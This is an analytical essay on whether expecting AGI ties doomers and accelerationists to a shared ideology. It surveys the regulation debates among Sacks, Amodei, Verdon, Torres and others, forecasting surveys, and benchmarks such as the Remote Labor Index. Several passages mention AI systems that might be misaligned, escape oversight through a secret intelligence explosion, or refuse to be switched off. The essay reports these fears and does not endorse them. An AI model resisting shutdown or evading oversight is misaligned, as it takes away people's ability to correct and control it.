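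In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Torres supports a permanent ban on trying to build superintelligence but doesn't think anyone is close to succeeding.

Sacks called AGI "overhyped" in August 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that pessimism about AI was a "self-inflicted injury". Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reports his worry that 1,200 different state laws would restrict innovation and make America lose its lead.

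| | Restrict AI | Speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Yudkowsky (May 2026) | Verdon (April 2026) |
| **AGI not soon** | Torres (review of a 2025 book) | Sacks (August 2025 and January 2026) |

Every combination of forecast and policy has at least one supporter, so neither a person's forecast about AGI nor their policy determines the other. But four people can't show that the two are unrelated. Imagine 100 people, half of whom expect AGI soon. If 25 people hold each combination, knowing someone's forecast doesn't help you guess their policy, and you will be right half the time. If 40 of the 50 who expect AGI soon want to restrict it, and 40 of the other 50 want to speed AI up, every combination still has supporters, but you will guess right 80% of the time. Converse would say that people's beliefs constrain one another in the second case.

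The first row is the one that matters for White and Doctorow, who say the people in it are alike. Converse found that leaders' beliefs fit together more tightly than their followers' do. So if expecting AGI led people to support a particular program, the effect should be strongest among people like Yudkowsky and Verdon, who have spent years thinking about AGI, but those two have ended up on opposite sides.

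### Degrees and changes of mind

Many people would not fit comfortably in any of the four cells. Buterin proposes d/acc as an alternative to e/acc, which means accelerating more carefully so that nobody loses control of AI or uses it to gain too much power. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies closest to superintelligence, and in September 2026 he called for "pacing the frontier". He wants rules for the most advanced models, which is far less than Yudkowsky wants and far more than Verdon wants.

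Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is even harder to classify. Shapira reports in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It* that Mostaque thinks disaster is as likely as not and that we have less than a thousand days to change course. Mostaque signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but he plans to build fully open-source AI for governments and give everyone access to AI, because he thinks this would improve our chances of surviving. He rates the danger higher than most people who work on AI risk do, yet his remedy is close to Verdon's.

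People also change their policy positions while still expecting superintelligence. In 2025 Altman wrote that AI had already crossed the "event horizon". Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his essay as making superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow down. He had expected superintelligence all along, so his forecast of its arrival can't explain the change.

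Sacks, by contrast, has changed what he says about the future more than his policy. In 2025 he mocked the idea of an AI improving itself until it left the others behind. By October 2026 he was saying that Anthropic was pushing ahead at extreme speed with recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. According to the Chinese blogger 历史的进城 (2026), in *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*, Sacks regards Amodei's call to control the pace of AI as an alibi in case that process runs out of control. Although Sacks didn't say he expects this to happen, he now takes self-improvement seriously enough to accuse a company of racing towards it, and he still opposes a regulator.

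Nobody has counted the people in each cell, and the numbers are probably changing. In February 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans described Senator Bernie Sanders as a lonely voice on the American left for taking advanced AI seriously. That November, according to Common Dreams, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to make pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence its top priority. Some conservatives are in the same cell. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) urged readers of The American Conservative not to let polarisation stop them thinking carefully about the technology.

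### Whom each side trusts

People who agree that AI needs limits can still disagree about who should set them. The table gives the main candidates.

| Who should decide | Who favours this | Why |
|---|---|---|
| States, by treaty | Yudkowsky | One reckless project anywhere could kill everyone |
| National regulators | Amodei | Companies should not be left to govern themselves |
| Markets and open release | Verdon | Many competing AIs will keep one another in check |
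| AI companies | Sacks | They set the pace, and customers punish unreliable models |
| Affected communities | Torres, Gebru's institute | The people whom AI harms should be able to refuse it |

A treaty is the natural choice for Yudkowsky because a national law would leave every other country free to build. But it would be hard to get other countries to sign. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join, and in autumn 2026 Shapira's reading list for *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* included a report that China had rejected Amodei's appeal. Yudkowsky would let the signatories bomb data centres in countries that defied the treaty, which Torres condemns as risking nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres's own moratorium would also need some threat of military force. This objection is fair because a town can refuse data centres only within its own limits, so any permanent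 worldwide ban needs something like Yudkowsky's treaty.

The institutions Torres prefers are also the least defined. Brennan notes that Torres talks a lot about deliberative democracy and Indigenous wisdom but gives few specifics. The research institute that Gebru founded is more concrete, at least about a community's right to refuse a system.

Amodei and Sacks argued about national regulators on X in August 2026, and Kahn (2026) gives both sides in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the notoriously slow office where Americans get their driving licences, and said models would queue for approval while China's went ahead. He also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules so burdensome that only Anthropic could easily comply. Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic has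 supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn sides with Amodei and repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to obey more regulations than OpenAI. The city has over 3,000 restaurants, so the rules haven't ended competition there.

Sacks would rather let the companies decide whether to slow down. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quoted his answer as "go ahead". He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier, so they can agree to slow it, and that if they insist on regulation first, they probably have another motive. He added that they would face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so caution was good business.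 In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described the fear of AI as "becoming a panic". The companies have partly taken this voluntary approach, promising at the White House that autumn to police themselves. Amodei had said a year earlier that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves.

Sacks says a regulator would handicap America against China, but a voluntary slowdown would delay America just as much. He could answer that companies, unlike a government agency, can speed up again the moment a rival gets close. But then the slowdown would last only until a rival started catching up, which is the situation that most worries the doomers.

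Verdon trusts neither governments nor a few large companies. He uses the phrase "emergent altruism", quoted in Truthdig, for the good that comes out of open competition, and contrasts it with the top-down altruism of people who want AGI regulated. He has discussed a "Second Amendment for AI" in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), and Torres had already compared the accelerationist position to the gun lobby's slogan about good guys with guns. Amodei's more practical objection is that even if a company publishes a model for anyone to use, training and running it still takes an enormous amount of computation, so open release only partly spreads power.

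Sacks summed up the quarrel by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI "too powerful to distribute" while his own side thinks it "too powerful to centralize". This is unfair to Amodei, who says he wants to leave room for open models, but it identifies a disagreement that has little to do with when AGI will arrive. Both men think frontier AI is very powerful, but Amodei is more afraid of what anybody might do with it, and Sacks of what a few people might do if they alone had it. People had the same disagreement about guns, printing presses and encryption without any forecast of AGI.

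People who oppose regulation also don't always trust markets. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes the administration's clash with Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people with no human involved. An official decided that such terms were too onerous, and when Anthropic wouldn't drop these two restrictions, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it usually keeps for companies like China's Huawei. The administration wanted companies "free to innovate" but punished one for limiting how the state could use its product.

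### Running the argument backwards

Critics who argue that people share an ideology because they expect AGI would also have to say that people who don't expect it share one. Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" that works by guessing the next word. Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner, describes it in nearly the same way, as statistical models and simulations. But Doctorow has spent much of his life campaigning against the power of technology companies, and Casado's firm invests in them.

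Both groups have plenty of members. Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, 2026) collects examples from the left. The Nation compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows about two plus three, and a host of the podcast Chapo Trap House responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what we would do if China got time travel first. Kagan-Kans thinks the left has abandoned the subject to the right. Bracy, who writes from the left, mostly agrees with him in *The Critics are Right*, though she points readers to a persuasive rebuttal by the technology writer Brian Merchant. She says many on the left think AI isn't the world-changing technology that both accelerationists and doomers say it is.

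The White House official Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of AGI arriving any time soon had been "disproven". Mowshowitz objects in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that officials who say this have usually ruled out only a very short window, and then make policy as though AGI were decades off. He compares them to someone who heard a warning about Covid in November 2019 and called it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody he knew was ill.

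Doctorow could reply that the comparison is lopsided, since not believing in something is rarely a doctrine. Two astrologers probably have more in common than two people who think horoscopes are nonsense. This was a strong reply in 2023, when hardly anyone outside a few circles expected AGI soon. It is weaker now that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance of AGI this century. Someone who says that AI can't reach AGI is also making a forecast, and has to explain why the trend will stop.

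Doctorow could also reply that he and Casado doubt AGI for different reasons and draw opposite conclusions. Casado's doubts are about how much computation it takes to simulate the world, and he concludes that governments can leave the industry alone. Doctorow thinks that investors have inflated a bubble and that talk of superintelligence distracts people from what companies are doing now. These differences are a good reason to say that the two don't share an ideology. But doomers such as Yudkowsky and accelerationists such as Verdon also expect AGI for a variety of reasons and draw opposite conclusions from it, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

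The argument from common effects also applies to the critics who make it. They say that talk of superintelligence helps AI companies by drawing attention away from present harm. But persuading a legislator that superintelligence is a fantasy also helps the companies trying to build it, since the legislator won't bother to regulate it. Maréchal calls the belief in imminent AGI "speculative hype", and Krishnan would hardly disagree. Judged by effects alone, Maréchal would belong in the industry's camp, which is absurd. Her work has other effects, since she also warns policymakers about the industry, but the same is true of doomers who campaign for a ban.

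### Agreement across forecasts

People with different forecasts sometimes want the same laws. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they argued that AI would spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. Later that year the two teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing eleven things they agreed on.

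Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything that people can do, faster and more cheaply. Their forecasts of it were far apart. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outdo the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

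Yet all of them wanted the law to make the leading developers disclose their safety measures. They also wanted independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what the companies were doing. They thought nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They agreed that alignment was unsolved and that people should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned.

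The two teams support some of the same policies for different reasons. Kokotajlo's team thinks that solving alignment is essential because other safeguards will fail against a superhuman system, while Narayanan and Kapoor think those safeguards will provide much of the protection. Both teams want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent one, but they grant that they might be wrong, and secrecy would make every kind of oversight harder in any case.

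This example has limits. Carlini's group had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. So the two teams agreed on policy partly because they agreed about the near future. Their list also leaves out the hard question, since none of its eleven points would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

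One of their shared forecasts already looks doubtful. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but Patel notes that a model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. This does not weaken the case for audits and whistleblower protection, because the two teams chose measures that would make sense whichever team turned out to be right.

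The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence went further and asked for a prohibition. Its demand contained no date for AGI and no P(doom), which made it easy for people with very different views to sign. Its signatories included both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. If the statement had required agreement about timing, or about whether humanity should ever have successors, far fewer people would have signed.

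Some alliances don't depend on any view of superintelligence. In December 2025 Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called for more limits on them. Fewer data centres would slow AI down, which doomers want, but a voter can oppose one in her county without having heard of AI alignment.

### Markets, with one exception

Torres answers much of this well in Truthdig, describing both camps as "extremely growthist, libertarian, neoliberal and pro-capitalism" and saying that longtermists merely tend to make an exception for AGI. If so, the doomers share the other camp's free-market politics and want regulation only because they think AGI might kill everyone.

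The careers of leading doomers suggest that people with the same political values can support opposite AI policies if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Torres says that Yudkowsky, who set out to speed AI up, later modified his libertarian views to allow for a ban, and Scott Alexander was willing to make a similar exception. These exceptions need not be inconsistent with libertarianism, because most libertarians want the state to stop people from killing each other, and Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence amounts to killing people.

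But the exception is large. A treaty that lets governments inspect the world's data centres and bomb the ones that break the rules would require more state power over an industry than most socialists have asked for. Its supporters trust states on this question far more than Verdon does, and he and Andreessen object to that trust.

Torres's generalisation also goes beyond the evidence. Torres quotes Bensinger and Shear, describes Yudkowsky's history, and then writes of what many longtermists think. Rethink Priorities, a research group that regularly surveys effective altruists, has found that most place themselves on the left or centre-left and only a small minority call themselves libertarians. "Libertarian" is therefore a poor description of the movement as a whole. The surveys don't refute Torres, though, because plenty of people on the centre-left like markets and economic growth, and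 a survey of all effective altruists includes many who have no strong view about AI.

In his August 2026 reply to critics, Amodei said that libertarians in Silicon Valley tend to see any regulation as slowing technology down and protecting the biggest companies, while people outside that bubble see it as a way to constrain corporations and help ordinary people. He thought both views too simple. Many of those who now want to restrict AI come from outside the bubble, and they aren't making an exception to their usual view of regulation. If Yudkowsky and Sanders both became convinced that superintelligence was safe, Yudkowsky might well go back to wanting it as soon as possible, but Sanders would still want to know who owned it.

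## Is forecasting AGI itself ideological?

Yudkowsky and Verdon can share a forecast without sharing an ideology only if people can predict AGI without taking a political side. Many critics of the AI industry think this is impossible. They say that anyone who predicts AGI has already judged which human abilities matter, or has given up on stopping the technology, or is helping its makers raise money, knowingly or not. These are the best available arguments for inferring a shared ideology from a shared forecast.

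### Which abilities count

Anyone who predicts AGI has to decide what a machine must be able to do to qualify, and that decision depends partly on values. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only non-physical tasks and sets a limit on cost, so a machine could meet it without being able to wash a patient or lay a brick. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, cites a cruder definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a profitable chatbot could qualify ahead of a far more capable system that was given away for free.

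*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that researchers should drop AGI as a goal because talk of it creates an illusion of consensus about what the field is trying to build and makes a choice between values look like a technical matter. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals instead, and let people from more disciplines and communities help choose them.

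The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of general intelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it must learn much about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument does not depend on such a philosophical idea. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans.

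Values do affect how people define AGI, but they also affect the definitions of many other things that people forecast. Government statisticians count someone as unemployed if she has no paid job and is looking for one. They leave out a father who looks after his children all day, and feminist economists have long complained that this reflects a judgement about whose work counts. Yet two economists with opposite politics can both predict that unemployment will reach 6% next year without agreeing on whether childcare should count as work, and everyone can later check whether they were right.

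Doomers could also make their case without the word "AGI". Their fears require only that a machine become much better than people at a few things, such as hacking, persuasion and AI research. Someone can predict that without thinking these are people's most valuable abilities, and a doomer may well think they aren't.

AI Now also complains that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate. He argued that people aren't set up to cooperate against climate change, so we should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. But besides forecasting that AGI is coming, he has to assume that it will come in time, that a machine can remove the obstacles to cutting emissions, and that the damage done meanwhile is worth it. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence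 to be capable of far more than that, yet he wants governments to shut the data centres down.

AI Now cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers as evidence that AGI isn't close. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a reasonable use of a survey, but it treats the arrival of AGI as a question that researchers can get right or wrong. A critic who argues this way can't consistently say that predicting AGI is only a statement of values.

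### Presenting a choice as a fact

Many people who predict AGI write as though nobody could prevent it. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies the idea to two essays that Altman and Amodei published within weeks of each other in autumn 2024.

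Altman's essay runs from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", as though each age had to follow the last. He sums up decades of rival research programmes and enormous investment in three words, "deep learning worked". Amodei's essay is about ten times as long and much more hedged. He says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets, but he predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and secure a lasting victory for liberal democracy, which is where he thinks humanity "was already headed". Both men acknowledge risks, but in Barkett's reading neither changes his account because of them. Neither mentions competitors, investors or revenue. The heads of two rival companies have good reason to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the resemblance comes partly from the position they share.

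Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two essays can't show whether readers believe them. Pérez-Urbina (*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, 2025) studied 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found that promises of utopia often came with claims that progress was inevitable. But the executives' views varied a good deal and became more polarised after ChatGPT launched.

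The critics have identified a real mistake, and a little arithmetic shows what it is. The chance that somebody builds AGI by a given date is roughly

P(AGI) = P(nobody stops it) × P(AGI, if nobody stops it)

Suppose a forecaster thinks companies have a 90% chance of building AGI if no one intervenes, and governments have a 30% chance of stopping them. She should put the chance of AGI at 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If she says 90%, she ignores the governments, and her audience may not notice that there is a decision to make about whether to stop the companies. Climate scientists avoid this mistake by publishing a separate projection for each path that emissions might take.

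Leading doomers don't claim that AGI is inevitable either. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with "if", and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, campaign for a law to make sure nobody does. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the heads of AI companies are scared of what they are building and would like something to defuse the race, but generally believe, wrongly, that nothing can, according to openparliament.ca. In his view, the race depends on huge numbers of computer chips, so it will slow down if nobody can get them.

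Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* misses this difference. It responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The essay argues that alarmists inside the industry overwhelmingly want us to accept AI as inevitable, so that we ask only how to build it, not whether to. That is a fair description of people who predict a catastrophe and keep working on AI. It doesn't fit Coxon, who had just quit his job, or Krueger and Yudkowsky, who spend their time arguing that we can refuse to build it.

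A critic could define the ideology as the belief that AGI is *inevitable*, which would be better than defining it as the expectation of AGI. This definition would include Verdon, who thinks the universe favours machine intelligence, and Altman, going by what he wrote in 2024. It would also include anyone who fears superintelligence but joins the race because he thinks somebody else is bound to win it. But it would exclude the doomers who want a ban, whom the critics most need to put in the same camp as Verdon.

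### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast of AGI may bring AGI closer, unlike a temperature projection, which doesn't warm the planet. Barkett draws on sociologists who study how promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, all of which make the promises easier to keep. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation at some vague point in the future. Ordinary hype fades quickly because people soon find out whether the product works. Almost nobody can check deep hype in the present, so it can hold investors' attention for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks this suits venture capitalists, who make money by backing companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously.

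Doomers helped start this process. According to Arc, DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit, and he became the company's first major investor with $2.25 million. Google later bought DeepMind for at least $400 million. Altman once joked that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI" than anyone else. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also argues that doomers inspired OpenAI and other leading companies by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. A Religion News Service commentary suggests that the warnings backfired because some people who hear that a technology could end the world conclude that they are the right people to control it.

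Still, belief can raise the chance of AGI without making every forecast of it accurate. Suppose the chance is 30% if nobody expects AGI, and every ten points of confidence among investors and engineers add five points to it. If they are all 90% confident, the chance is 30 + 45, or 75%, so they are overconfident even though their confidence raised the chance. Their confidence would match the chance only at 60%.

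Sometimes believing in a technology does almost nothing to bring it about. In the 1980s the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for new military capabilities and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now says the initiative failed even by its own goals. Despite the money and expectations, the methods of the time didn't work well enough.

Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under the next lorry, officials can close it before the lorry crosses. Whether a forecast of superintelligence speeds it up or slows it down depends on what the people who hear it want. Altman and Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari both took the idea seriously, but he helped found a company to build superintelligence and she asked Congress to ban it. If the forecast itself contained a political program, they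 should have drawn more similar conclusions.

Doomers' forecasts may be self-fulfilling in a way that climate scientists' forecasts are not. Each time doomers explain why AGI is coming, they may make it more likely. This gives them a reason to be careful about what they say in public, but it doesn't show that they agree with the people who take advantage of the publicity.

### Whom the forecast helps

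Political scientists mostly use "ideology" descriptively, for any set of political ideas that fit together. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three grounds on which people criticise a set of beliefs as ideological. The believers may be making a certain kind of mistake, such as treating something people created as a fact of nature. The beliefs may help some people keep power over others. Or people may hold them for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as the interests of their class.

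The argument from common effects uses "ideological" in the sense that concerns power, so belief in superintelligence is ideological if it strengthens AI companies, even when the believer is sincere and hates those companies. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy us also looks like one that deserves a massive share of society's resources. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, says the line between boosters and doomers is less clear than people suppose, because both "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". AI Now adds that talk of existential risk encourages an arms race, since a government that believes in the danger will want to keep the technology from China.

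The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the most detailed version in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that doomers wanted to slow AI down, but gave the companies free publicity by saying that language models were about to change the world. In his view, this made the companies rich and powerful and helped persuade the White House that the models were vital to the nation's survival. Marcus thinks this may partly explain why the Pentagon was so aggressive when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. He doesn't side with the accelerationists, and he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety. He worries that if doomers keep raising false alarms, nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

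The usual reply is that the fear of AI is older than the AI companies. Vinge wrote about the danger in 1993 and Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, while DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that the claim of a corporate PR stunt was "demonstrably false", though he granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to hype their products.

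Defenders of the doomers also say that if warnings of doom sold AI, every company would issue them. Meta didn't for years, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, mocked the doomers. Mistral and DeepSeek, which also build large models, have said little about extinction. This argument has weakened since LeCun left Meta. Alexandr Wang, who succeeded him as the company's leading voice on AI, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of superintelligence.

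Other warnings are hard to explain as marketing because the people who gave them made sacrifices to do so. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares for the same reason.

These replies count against the claim that companies invented the danger, but Marcus doesn't make that claim. He writes that the road was mostly paved with good intentions. In Geuss's terms, the replies are about where the belief came from and whether people hold it honestly. The argument from common effects is about what the belief does, so refuting it takes evidence about effects.

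The evidence is mixed on whether doomers' warnings have helped the AI industry. Investment in AI grew enormously while they were issuing the warnings, but ChatGPT became popular at the same time, and investors could see for themselves that hundreds of millions of people were using it. More recently the warnings have done the industry some harm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people more senior than Coxon had said the same thing at least four times since 2023. The difference was that more people heard it this time and the political climate had changed. Within three months, members of Congress were calling for a pause.

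Defining a shared ideology as helping the same powerful people may be sensible for studying power, but it is a strange way to decide what two people have in common. Under that definition, Yudkowsky and Verdon could share an ideology in 2023 and stop sharing it in 2026 without either changing his mind, because the same words can strengthen an industry in one year and threaten it in another.

In the critical sense, too, an ideological belief may be true or false. People in a besieged city may keep a bad governor because they believe the enemy is strong. The belief helps him, and he may encourage it for that reason, but it may still be true.

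### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

People's politics can influence what they believe about facts. In an experiment, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) showed one way this happens, which they called "solution aversion". People doubt a problem exists when they dislike the remedy that comes with it. Republican and Democratic participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others about one that relied on the free market, such as profitable green technology.

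Among Republicans who read about regulation, 22% believed that temperatures would rise by at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats were about equally likely to believe it in either case. Another experiment found a similar bias among supporters of gun control, who were more inclined to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the remedy they read about was looser gun laws.

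Campbell and Kay changed only the remedy, so their results are evidence that the remedy caused the doubt. But their experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so the 22% and the 55% came from a few dozen Republicans at most. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many small experiments from those years, and the real effect may be much smaller.

If AI works the same way, people who dislike regulation should tend to doubt that superintelligence is dangerous, because doomers present a ban as the remedy. Sacks and Casado fit this pattern. People who dislike big companies should tend to doubt that AGI is coming at all, because the companies present cheap electricity and light rules as the way to prepare for it. This would help explain why *Defector* calls today's models "Autocorrect" and *Jacobin* calls extinction a "fantasy". These guesses come from a handful of cases, but they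 could be tested. Researchers could give two groups the same forecast of AGI, tell one group that the right response is a treaty and the other that it is subsidies, and ask both whether they believe the forecast.

The same theory makes it harder to treat the forecast that doomers and accelerationists share as a sign of shared politics. The forecast suits Verdon's politics, since he likes the policies he thinks AGI calls for. Yudkowsky came to it with libertarian politics and a wish to build AI quickly, yet it led him to support a ban. If he had reasoned as Campbell and Kay's Republicans did, he would have decided that the danger was exaggerated.

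Torres's supporters could argue instead that both men believe in AGI out of wishful thinking, because both want a posthuman future. That is plausible for the early Extropians, who hoped for superintelligence decades before anyone had much evidence that it was near. But it is unlikely to explain why most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expect AGI this century. Even where the explanation is right, the critics need evidence of the shared hope beyond the forecast itself, because other people reach the same forecast without that hope.

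Such an explanation would not show that the forecast is false either, since a belief's origin can differ from its merits. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), for example, describes how the fear that war would destroy civilisation suddenly became common after the First World War. The war had killed no larger a share of people than earlier great wars, but it shocked Europeans who thought humanity had outgrown such things, so the fear came largely from disappointment. Less than thirty years later, physicists built weapons that gave people much better grounds for that fear.

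### A rabbit or a duck

The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel thinks arguments about AI doom are hard to judge because people don't consider them one at a time. Her essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* compares the doomers' case with that of the "normalists", who expect society to adapt to AI as it did to electricity. She found each case convincing while reading it but could not hold both in her mind at once. She concludes that they are rival worldviews, each combining basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. Because these parts support one another, a reader may not notice that one of them is faulty, or that someone has slipped in a value she doesn't share.

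This is a serious challenge to anyone who treats forecasts as separate from values, and Samuel directs it at both sides. According to an editor's summary in Vox's *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, she thinks neither side may have the best way of seeing AI. But she judges a worldview by taking it apart, which she couldn't do if its forecasts and values were inseparable.

Yudkowsky has said that superintelligence is the only thing our species can bet on if it is to colonise the galaxies. Readers of his warnings might not notice this value, but it plays no part in his argument that a superintelligence built today would kill everyone. He puts the odds of that at 99.5%, and someone with no interest in galaxies could check his reasons and agree. The value does explain why he wants a superintelligence eventually. The normalists assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for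 people to have time to adapt. This also needs checking, and because it is an assumption about facts, someone who hopes it is true can still find out that it isn't.

Accelerationists don't fit either of Samuel's pictures. Verdon expects machines to surpass us, as the doomers do, but expects no catastrophe, as the normalists do. He could not combine these forecasts if each camp's forecasts and values were inseparable.

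### Keeping score

Forecasters can now check some of their predictions about AI's abilities. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Its score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model had scored 41.3%.

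Choosing what to put in such a test also involves values. The index measures work that people sell online and leaves out childcare and plumbing. But once Mazeika and colleagues had chosen the projects, the agents' results didn't depend on anyone's politics.

The results count against some sceptics. In the summer of 2025 Marcus wrote that he could hardly find a domain in which language models act without human intervention, and that he saw no evidence they could outcompete people at anything except menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. Alexander makes a similar complaint about Pinker, who has doubted since GPT-2 in 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. When a forecast keeps failing, that is evidence about the reasoning behind it. If Marcus was wrong about the models, some of what he calls hype was accurate prediction, though it may still have enriched the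 companies, as he says.

The index shows that predictions of this kind can fail in public, though *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats such failure as difficult or impossible. It doesn't show that AGI is near. On most of its projects, the agent's work was still worse than the professional's, and an agent that could match every freelancer might still be unable to run a company or found a new science.

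Predictions about control are much harder to score. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares defend theirs with parables and analogies rather than a testable case. The complaint has some merit, since an agent's score on freelance work doesn't show whether a far more capable successor would let anyone switch it off. Even one of the best test questions that Rosenberg and colleagues found would have only slightly narrowed the gap between the worried and the sceptical by 2030. But the opposite forecast, that many AIs will keep one another in check, is no easier to test in advance.

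No score can settle whether any of this is good. A client who gets a logo for a tenth of the price and the designer who used to draw it can agree on every figure in the index and still disagree about that. Even if Yudkowsky and Verdon had both predicted the 41.3% exactly, Yudkowsky would still have asked Congress to stop the companies, and Verdon would have asked it not to interfere with them.
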